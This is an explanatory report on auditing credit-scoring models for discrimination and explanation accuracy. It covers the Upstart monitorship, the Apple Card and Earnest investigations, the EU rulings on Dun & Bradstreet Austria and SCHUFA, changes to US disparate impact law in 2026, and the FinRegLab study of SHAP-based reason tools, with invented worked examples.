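A model without proxies can still approve one group much less often than another. Relman Colfax measured gaps in approvals with the adverse impact ratio (AIR), and gaps in interest rates and risk scores with the standardized mean difference (SMD):

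AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

SMD = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants

For example, if a lender approves 420 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants, the AIR is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If Black borrowers pay an average interest rate of 22 percent and white borrowers pay 20.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the SMD is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25.

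The firm treated a gap as meaningful if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, meaning an AIR below 0.90 or an SMD above 0.30. The approval gap in the example would qualify, since it is about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, but the pricing gap would not. Employment law commonly uses an AIR of 0.80 as a rule of thumb. Relman Colfax chose a stricter limit because it is easier to build and test alternatives to an automated credit model than to a hiring procedure.

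The AIR compares only approval rates, so it can miss large differences in refusal rates. A lender that approves 92 percent of one group and 98 percent of another has an AIR of 0.94, which passes, even though the lender refuses the first group four times as often.

The two measures are also linked in Upstart's system. The AI model predicts default and early repayment, a pricing engine turns the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses applicants whose rate would exceed every eligible lender's maximum. When a bank's maximum is lower, more of the gap tends to appear in approvals and less in prices. The team's main test used a large partner bank with the highest maximum on the platform, so a bank with a lower maximum could have had a wider approval gap.

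### Three steps, and the findings

Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. At the time, regulators and many courts accepted such claims in lending. The analysis had three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need?

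In the first step, the team did not adjust for income, debts or credit scores. Adjusting for them can help an investigator find out whether a loan officer treated similar people differently. But in a review of an automated model, it means assuming that the lender is right to use those factors as it does, which is part of what the third step is meant to test.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90. Asian, Hispanic and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced higher interest rates, though none of these gaps exceeded the SMD limit of 0.30.

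The team again found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants in the third quarter of 2021, and this time the gap in the AI model's risk scores was also large enough for the team to count it as a disparity. Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022 showed the same pattern in approvals, but the team did not repeat its detailed analysis for that period. Because of the publication ban, outsiders don't know how far below 0.90 the AIR was.

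These findings do not establish illegal discrimination. Relman Colfax said that, in its experience, credit models often show a gap of this size for at least one group. For the second step, it assumed, without testing, that Upstart could prove a business need for accurate predictions. The analysis then depended on whether a fairer model was available.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

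The team retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of its existing inputs. It also varied the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how complex the model may become. It then measured each retrained model's accuracy and gaps between groups. The team used estimates of race to compare the models, but race was never an input to them.

Relman Colfax would recommend an alternative model only if it passed normal validation checks and did not perform meaningfully worse than the current model. The alternative also could not create a new meaningful gap for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or become much less accurate for another group. For example, the firm would accept an alternative that raised the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowered it for women from 0.99 to 0.98, because the ratio for women would stay far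 above 0.90. If the AIR for Hispanic applicants fell from 0.91 to below 0.90, the firm would reject the alternative, however much it helped Black applicants.

Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gaps. In the third report, Relman Colfax focused on two that remained. It measured accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers both default and early repayment. Lower scores are better, and the firm allowed an increase of up to 10 points.

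| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improves | Improves more, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so its direct revenue would have risen under either model, while its partners would have borne the expected losses. Those profit estimates assume that Upstart's current model is exactly right about every borrower, which Relman Colfax knew was untrue.

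Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the current model did, so its lost accuracy probably had more to do with early repayment. That weakens the worry that it would have led to loans for people who could not repay them. Model 4 mislabelled fewer good borrowers as defaulters, but it missed more of the people who did default.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the results applied to a version no longer in use. The firm therefore recommended its method for future versions instead of a particular replacement. It had not yet checked whether Model 2 would be less accurate for some groups than for others.

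### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

The parties could not agree on what "meaningfully worse" meant. Upstart's model did better on some samples of borrowers than on others. Relman Colfax measured this variation and used it to set a range, called the Uncertainty Interval, around the model's average score. It considered an alternative model acceptable if its average score fell within that range. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same samples and checked whether one was consistently better.

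The table below uses invented accuracy scores, where higher is better, for two models tested on five samples.

| Sample | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.666 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.682 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.710 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.721 | 0.007 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.006 |

The current model's standard error is about 0.010, which gives a 68 percent Uncertainty Interval, the kind Relman Colfax used, of 0.690 to 0.710. The alternative passes because its average, 0.694, falls within that interval. But the current model scores higher on all five samples, by an average of 0.006. The 95 percent interval for that difference is about 0.003 to 0.009, which excludes zero, so the alternative fails Upstart's test.

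Upstart has the better statistical argument. Sample 1 is hard for both models and sample 5 is easy for both, so most of the variation in the current model's scores is irrelevant to which model is better. Comparing the models on the same samples removes that variation. The Uncertainty Interval also depends on the number of samples. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 samples instead of five would have reduced the allowance in the real test from 10 points to about 5, though it thought 5 was probably too narrow because the extra samples overlapped. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed. Upstart also argued that it sells accurate predictions to lenders and investors, who can take their money elsewhere if loans perform badly.

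Relman Colfax's best argument is that a difference in accuracy can be real but too small to matter. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Developers have already tuned the current model to do well on the chosen measure, so alternatives will usually score slightly lower. A company that insists on equal accuracy may then search for fairer models before every update and almost never adopt one. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that this process could become "window-dressing". Under the official commentary on lending law at the time, the test was only whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means.

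To see whether small losses of accuracy persist, the team trained two models on older loans and tested them on loans from the first quarter of 2019. On loans from the training period, the fairer model's error score was 8.9 points worse than the other model's. On the later loans, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it was better on two of five samples. This supports the monitor's position only weakly, because the team used a simplified version of Upstart's model, tested it on only one later quarter, and chose which inputs to drop using data that included the later loans.

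A lender could avoid much of this dispute by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, based on what the loss would cost. It could then use Upstart's paired comparison to check whether the loss is below that limit. In the invented example, a limit of 0.010 would allow the alternative, since the whole interval from 0.003 to 0.009 lies below it. A limit of 0.005 falls inside the interval, so the comparison would not settle whether the loss is acceptable. Relman Colfax reported that some lenders already use fixed limits, such as a 5 percent drop in a standard accuracy measure. The limit is still a business and legal judgement, but an auditor can check whether the lender tolerates similar losses elsewhere.

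Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a definition of a less discriminatory algorithm cannot be purely quantitative and must include a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on a company's ability to search for alternatives, but describe those limits as weak in a formal sense. Their argument for a reasonableness standard fits the Upstart case, where the team found a plausible candidate but the parties could not agree whether it was good enough.

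### What Upstart adopted

Upstart followed most of the other recommendations. According to the final report, it improved the disparate impact tests it runs before every model update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and the monitor's method for finding proxies, and tightened its limits on age-related inputs. It refused to adopt the Uncertainty Interval. Relman Colfax did not report that Upstart had deployed a less discriminatory model.

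Upstart also told the monitor that it had a better search method, based on adversarial debiasing. In this technique, a second model detects group disparities in the first, and training uses its results to reduce the disparities while preserving accuracy. Upstart planned to use the method to reduce disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80, citing operating costs, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax thought that if the new method worked, Upstart should use it for every AIR below 0.90.

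The monitorship ended before the firm had validated this method or verified Upstart's statement that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, so the public has only Upstart's own claims on both points.

### The applicants nobody observed

Like any lender, Upstart had no repayment data for applicants it had refused or who had declined its offer. If an earlier version of the model wrongly marked a group of applicants as risky, the next version learned from data that left out the people in that group who would have repaid.

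A fairer alternative model may approve people whom the current model refuses, and those people have no repayment records. The team could calculate how many more loans each alternative would produce, but it could not observe whether the newly approved applicants would have repaid. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, Upstart's model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. If the same was true of refused applicants, the estimated losses for lenders and investors were too high. But the borrowers in the check had all passed an earlier version of Upstart's model, so they may not resemble the people it turned away.

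A lender could fill some of this gap by approving a small random sample of applicants just beyond its cut-off. Suppose it made 500 such loans with a predicted default rate of 20 percent, and 15 percent defaulted. If defaults were independent, that would be almost three standard errors below the prediction, which is good evidence that the model overestimates risk near the cut-off. The lender would have to accept some extra defaults, and some borrowers would be left with debts they could not repay. It would still learn nothing about applicants far beyond the cut-off.

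### Disparate impact law in 2026

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), had contained text supporting disparate impact claims since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that text in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and it now states that ECOA does not authorise such claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

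By the spring, the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

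According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of ECOA. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to challenge the rule. Their lawyers include LDF, one of the parties to the Upstart agreement, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

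The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. That law covers mortgages and home improvement loans, but not most personal loans. Federal law also still bans using race or a close proxy for it, so the proxy test remains directly relevant.

The CFPB has also restricted special purpose credit programs, which ECOA allows for helping disadvantaged groups. When the parties reached their impasse, Upstart proposed a program that would give some applicants lower rates based on where they lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it. HousingWire reports that the 2026 rule adds prohibitions and conditions for such programs, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew its earlier guidance on them in June.

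States can set their own rules, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection could apply to a search like Relman Colfax's. Supporters of such a search can answer that the resulting model doesn't use an applicant's race as an input and applies the same formula to everyone, while opponents can reply that the lender chose that formula partly for its effect on a racial group. If a lender keeps records of its search, including the AIR of each model it rejected, both sides may therefore cite them in court.

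## Investigations after a complaint: Apple Card, a Massachusetts student lender and Dun and Bradstreet Austria

Relman Colfax could examine Upstart's model because Upstart agreed, but public authorities can demand records without a company's consent. They did so in New York and Vienna after customers complained about decisions that nobody would explain, and the Massachusetts attorney general used similar powers against a student lender.

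### Apple Card: the complaint and the records

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that Apple Card, then three months old, had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and Banking Dive reported that his credit score was lower than hers. A customer service agent could not give him a reason. An Apple co-founder then tweeted that he had also received much better terms than his wife.

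Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions. Within days it reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The increases could have been corrections, or just a quick way to quiet public criticism.

The New York State Department of Financial Services spent over a year investigating. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They also obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

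The department analysed these data with regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor, here sex, while holding others constant. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or caused by a neutral rule.

Goldman also had to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. It named factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, and the department judged that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. The department did not describe rerunning the model to check that these factors had produced the decisions.

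Lenders may not consider an applicant's sex, and the department did not publish how it determined which applicants were women. Relman Colfax estimated sex from first names, which introduces errors that usually shrink the measured gap. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply and their true approval rates are 64 and 56 percent, mislabelling a random tenth of each group would reduce the measured gap from 8 points to 6.4.

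The department also left out the list of credit characteristics, the size of any remaining gap, and whether "outcomes" meant approvals, credit limits or both. The last omission matters because the original complaint was about a credit limit, not a refusal.

### What "similar applicants had similar outcomes" can show

In this invented example, a lender sorts 1,000 men and 1,000 women into two score bands. It approves 80 percent of applicants in the high band and 40 percent in the low band, whatever their sex.

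| | In the high band | In the low band | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600, of whom 480 approved | 400, of whom 160 approved | 640 (64%) |
| Women | 400, of whom 320 approved | 600, of whom 240 approved | 560 (56%) |

A regression that includes only sex finds that women are 8 percentage points less likely to get the card. Once it includes the score band as well, the gap is zero. The difference between the two results is the effect of the band on approval multiplied by the difference in how many men and women are in the high band:

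(80% − 40%) × (60% − 40%) = 8%

Both results are correct because the lender treats women and men in the same band alike but approves a smaller share of women overall. The adverse impact ratio is 0.56 ÷ 0.64 = 0.875, which is below Relman Colfax's limit of 0.90 and would have counted as a meaningful gap.

The New York finding is good evidence that Goldman did not apply a harsher standard to women with the same credit records, partly because the data set was large. If half of 400,000 applicants were women and about 60 percent of all applicants were approved, the standard error of the difference in approval rates would be roughly 0.15 percentage points, so even a half-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

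But an average over all women can hide a serious problem for a few of them. If 5 percent of women, perhaps those whose family accounts are mostly in a husband's name, were 10 percentage points less likely to get the card than comparable men, the average gap would be half a percentage point. A statistician would detect that gap in a sample this large, but a regulator might still call the outcomes "similar".

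### Should an investigator control for credit history?

The law allows lenders to offer different terms based on objective differences in creditworthiness. If people in the high band repay more often, a lender has a good reason to approve more of them. An investigator who ignores the band can't distinguish that lender from one that secretly marks women down, because both would show a gap in approvals between men and women.

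Controls also help explain the couples' complaints. Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal terms. The department found that these spouses typically had different credit scores and often different credit histories. One spouse might have a mortgage and several cards, while the other had a single card.

The objection is that a control variable can itself reflect the disparity. A spouse who helps to pay a mortgage but isn't named on it gets no credit history from those payments. Suppose this is true of 200 of the 600 women in the low band, and they would have reached the high band if the mortgage had been on their records. Then 600 of the 1,000 women would have been in the high band, and the lender would have approved 64 percent of women, the same as men. The whole gap would come from whose name is on the mortgage, but a regression that controls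 for the band would show no difference between men and women.

The department accepted the general point, writing that lawful credit scoring can still "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". It gave the example of payday loans, small, expensive loans that New York bans. Payday lenders don't typically report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones frequently appear on credit reports, so these loans can lower a borrower's credit score but rarely raise it. The department also warned that developers who test new models on old lending data can preserve past bias.

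Repayment records can be used to test a control. If the low band reflects the same risk for both sexes, men and women in it should default at about the same rate. If, say, 10 percent of the men default but only 6 percent of the women, the band understates how reliable the women are. By March 2021 Goldman should have had more than a year of repayments on the earliest cards, though none from the people it had refused. The department published no such comparison.

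Its evidence is therefore much stronger on deliberate discrimination than on disparate impact. Relman Colfax left credit variables out of its first comparison at Upstart, but an investigator with the data can easily calculate the gap with and without them. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the gap depends on those controls.

### The Massachusetts case: missing tests and school default rates

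In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office set out its allegations in the settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and because the case settled, no court tested the evidence.

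The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact or tested the effect of certain inputs. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the fair lending policy. An internal auditor could have checked for these certificates without any knowledge of machine learning. According to the office, the compliance officer never received one.

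Earnest's older refinancing model was a scorecard with inputs and weights that people had chosen. The attorney general alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate decisions made under the refinancing system. A model trained this way can predict the old decisions very accurately and reproduce any flaws in them, so a validator who measured only how well it matched past approvals would rate it highly.

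Until September 2017 the scorecard also used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because they had studied at different colleges. The attorney general alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms, but published no figures.

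The result would depend heavily on the choice of controls. If the two bands in the example above were colleges with low and high default rates, and the two groups were white and Black applicants, a regression that controlled for the college's default rate would show no gap, because it would remove the effect of the input under investigation.

Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, a practice that the attorney general said continued until June 2023. This fixed rule ran before the full application, so testing only the scoring model would have missed it.

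### Denial reasons from a drop-down menu

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. At Earnest, employees who turned down an application chose up to three reasons from a menu. The attorney general alleged that various versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, such as the college's default rate and the type of degree. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

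An investigator can establish this failure of explanation faithfulness from ordinary records. If an input can cause a refusal but is not on the list of reasons, some letters are bound to be wrong, however the model works internally.

Earnest later used a model to generate its reasons for denying applicants. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the company sent the file to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without seeing how it reached its decision. This review could supply a reason for the letter without making the letter more accurate.

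### What Earnest has to test

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its lending models and automatic refusal rules for fairness every year. It must also define events that trigger extra tests, which may include a new or updated model or a credible complaint from an employee. The company must monitor decisions in which staff use their own judgement as well.

Earnest has to keep an inventory of each model's training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and fairness results. For each applicant, it must keep the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, any price offered and any later default. With these records, an investigator could reconstruct a refusal even after Earnest had replaced the model.

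Under two requirements about the reasons in denial letters, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and be able to check the accuracy of each reason in every letter. It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model.

The agreement sets no fairness measure or pass mark and does not require Earnest to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Earnest could report an adverse impact ratio of 0.82 and argue that it was acceptable, or it could choose a test that controls for most of the model's inputs. Earnest reviews its own compliance and decides whether to bring in an outside reviewer. The attorney general receives an initial report and then annual reports for three years, and can demand raw data on Massachusetts consumers, but the agreement does not require either side to publish the results.

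The National Law Review contrasts the case with the federal government's retreat from disparate impact. A state can keep disparate impact testing going, but outsiders will learn less about Earnest's models than they did about Upstart's.

### A refusal over €10 a month

The Austrian case concerned an explanation that did not match the decision. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court documents as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. CK asked how the agency had reached that result.

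She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A credit agency could try to avoid giving this information by arguing that it only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision. The lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

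The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) summarises the judgment as holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score decisively guides another company's action and that action significantly affects the person.

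CK had already won an order for more information in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the order. The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard her appeal, noticed that the information she had received, including a score, indicated very good credit. But the assessment actually used had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting".

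An example shows why that explanation was hard to believe. Suppose an agency rates a customer 90, 80, 85 and 85 out of 100 on four factors. With equal weights, the score is 85. If the phone company accepts anyone above 50 but refuses this customer, the weights were not equal, the agency sent a different score, or the company used other information. The customer can see that something is wrong but can't tell which of these is true.

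An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

### What a person may learn, and what a court may see

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency had to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the actual result. Even an accurate general account of how credit scoring works would not explain that difference.

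The judges held that an explanation must let people see which of their data the system used. They did not adopt the expert's list, and they held that a complex formula alone, or a description of every step, would be too hard to understand. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

Such an answer is easy to understand but can mislead by omission. An agency might truthfully write that a longer time at the same address would have added 2 points, without mentioning that a different age would have added 30. The applicant would also find it hard to verify the 2 points without access to the model.

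If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority could use the protected material to check that the explanation was true. The Court of Justice's answer concentrates on balancing the interests and sets out no procedure for testing accuracy. But an authority that has the formula and CK's data can recalculate her score, change her age or address, and compare the results with what the agency told her. That would be strong evidence about one person's explanation, but very weak evidence about whether the agency scores women or immigrants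 fairly as groups.

### What the national courts did next

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body less than two weeks after the judgment. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that companies must give it any secrets they rely on, and that it could impose fines. In a later decision released by the privacy group noyb (2025), the authority gave a credit agency four weeks to explain a score, including the importance of each input.

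A German court explained most clearly what an explanation should contain when it decided the original SCHUFA dispute in late 2025. The claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA sent the lender a score of 85.96 percent, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score and explain how changes to the data would alter it. SCHUFA could keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court let the data protection authority decide how to enforce this, and allowed an appeal.

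Other courts have since made it harder to reach that stage. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had relied on the general importance of such scores to the agency's customers, but the higher court required a finding that a specific automated decision had affected him.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up a similar issue on 21 October 2026. The claimants in four cases already had tables of their scores, the estimated probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data used, but they wanted to know more about the method (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), what matters is whether a company bases its contract decision decisively on the score. The court set aside the earlier judgments, and n-tv's *Auskunft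 über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the cases return to Dresden for a new hearing. SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now, though *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that the judges strengthened consumers' position on proof.

Applicants need evidence of how much weight the score carried, which usually only the lender knows. In the Wiesbaden case, the lender confirmed that it requested the score for every application. A court in Bamberg inferred the score's importance partly from banks' letters, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. An applicant without either kind of evidence may never get to question whether the explanation is true.

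It is unconfirmed whether the Vienna court has since ruled in CK's own case. SCHUFA announced in April 2025 that it would replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria and a fixed number of points for each. Consumers could then add up their scores and catch an arithmetic mistake or a wrong entry without going to court, but they would still need data on other people's repayments to judge whether the points were justified.

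## The FinRegLab study: do explanation tools give a credit model's real reasons?

CK went to court in Austria to find out why an automated assessment had counted against her. A US lender that turns down an application must give the applicant its principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the decision came from a model with hundreds of inputs, the lender usually runs a second program, called an explanation tool, to identify the inputs that most affected the decision.

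The non-profit research group FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test explanation tools on credit models. They published the results in 2022 and updated them in July 2023.

### The duty to give reasons

The duty comes from ECOA. The CFPB's official commentary to Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. If an automatic rule caused the refusal, the letter must name the factor that triggered the rule, such as a bankruptcy.

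The commentary otherwise requires little. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The CFPB thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets lenders choose among methods for selecting the reasons.

The bureau once gave more specific advice about AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to JD Supra's summary, the bureau warned that lenders may violate ECOA if they use a model so complex that they can't say why they refused someone. The bureau also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of tools that only approximate a model. A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), dealt with lenders that use AI and take their reasons from the bureau's sample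 forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons when they deny credit. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the three main changes in the April 2026 rule, and none of them concerns denial notices. NCLC (2025) argues that consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. However, the CFPB has no current circular telling lenders to test the tools that produce those reasons.

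Colorado will add a state duty on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). But the data alone doesn't give customers the reasons for a denial, because a list of 600 values doesn't show which four counted most.

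Federal bank supervisors have said less about this. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's new framework ignores the fair lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### How a tool shares out a score

Most of the tools that did well in the study use SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score:

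φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The last bracket is the change in score when input i switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could switch.

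Suppose a model takes 10 points off a score only if income is low and debt is high, and a refused applicant has both traits. The table shows the points lost as the inputs change from a reference person's values to the applicant's, first using a reference person with neither trait and then one who already has high debt.

| Inputs with the applicant's values | Reference has neither trait | Reference has high debt |
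|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | −10 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −10 | −10 |
| **Income's share** | **−5** | **−10** |
| **Debt's share** | **−5** | **0** |

In the first case, whichever input switches second causes the whole drop. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the 10 points. In the second case, switching debt changes nothing, so income gets all 10. The model and the decision are the same in both cases, but one letter would cite income and debt and the other would cite only income.

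Tools usually average over a whole reference group. If 60 of 100 people in the group have neither trait and 40 have high debt, income gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points and debt gets 3. A validator who sees only the 7 and 3 can't tell whether they reflect the model or the choice of group.

A refused applicant might instead ask what would happen if just one thing changed. A higher income alone would restore all 10 points, and so would lower debt alone. By that measure, each trait is worth 10 points rather than 5. Both answers are correct, so it is hard to say that a model has one set of "real" reasons.

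The commentary to Regulation B allows lenders to compare an applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. For example, a points-based scorecard might give an applicant 10 points for income and 20 for debts. If applicants near the pass mark averaged 25 for income and 28 for debts, income would be the bigger shortfall in that comparison, at 15 points against 8. If the averages for all applicants were 30 and 45, debts would be the bigger shortfall in the other comparison, at 25 against 20. If the letter had room for only one reason, the lender's choice of comparison would determine which one appeared.

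With 652 inputs, SHAP's formula covers more combinations than any computer could work through one by one, so tools use approximations. Filling in reference values can also create people who could not exist, such as someone with five credit cards and no credit limit, and the tool's explanation then depends on how the model scores them.

### What the study tested

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used records from one of the three big US credit bureaus on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They split these people roughly in half for training and testing. The models predicted whether a person would default on any card within two years. Among people in the test half with a known outcome, 15 percent defaulted.

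The team built two simple models that used 44 inputs and two complex ones that used all 652. The simple models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network. The complex ones were a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The team compared their accuracy using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 0.820 for the logistic regression, 0.802 for the small network, 0.860 for the large one and 0.871 for XGBoost.

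Seven companies supplied tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Tools from five of them gave reasons for refusals, and the team added four open-source versions of its own. Each tool had to identify four inputs behind each of 3,000 refusals. A person counted as refused if the XGBoost model put their chance of default above 10 percent.

The nine sets of answers fall into three types:

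- **Raw SHAP** (three companies, one open-source version) picks the four inputs that raised the predicted risk most.
- **Absolute SHAP** (one company, one open-source version) picks the four with the largest effect in either direction. It can therefore list something that helped the applicant. If a long credit history cut the predicted risk by 8 points and high card balances raised it by 6, the history comes first.
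- **LIME** (one company, two open-source versions) invents applicants similar to the real one, scores them with the model, and fits a simple straight-line formula to the results.

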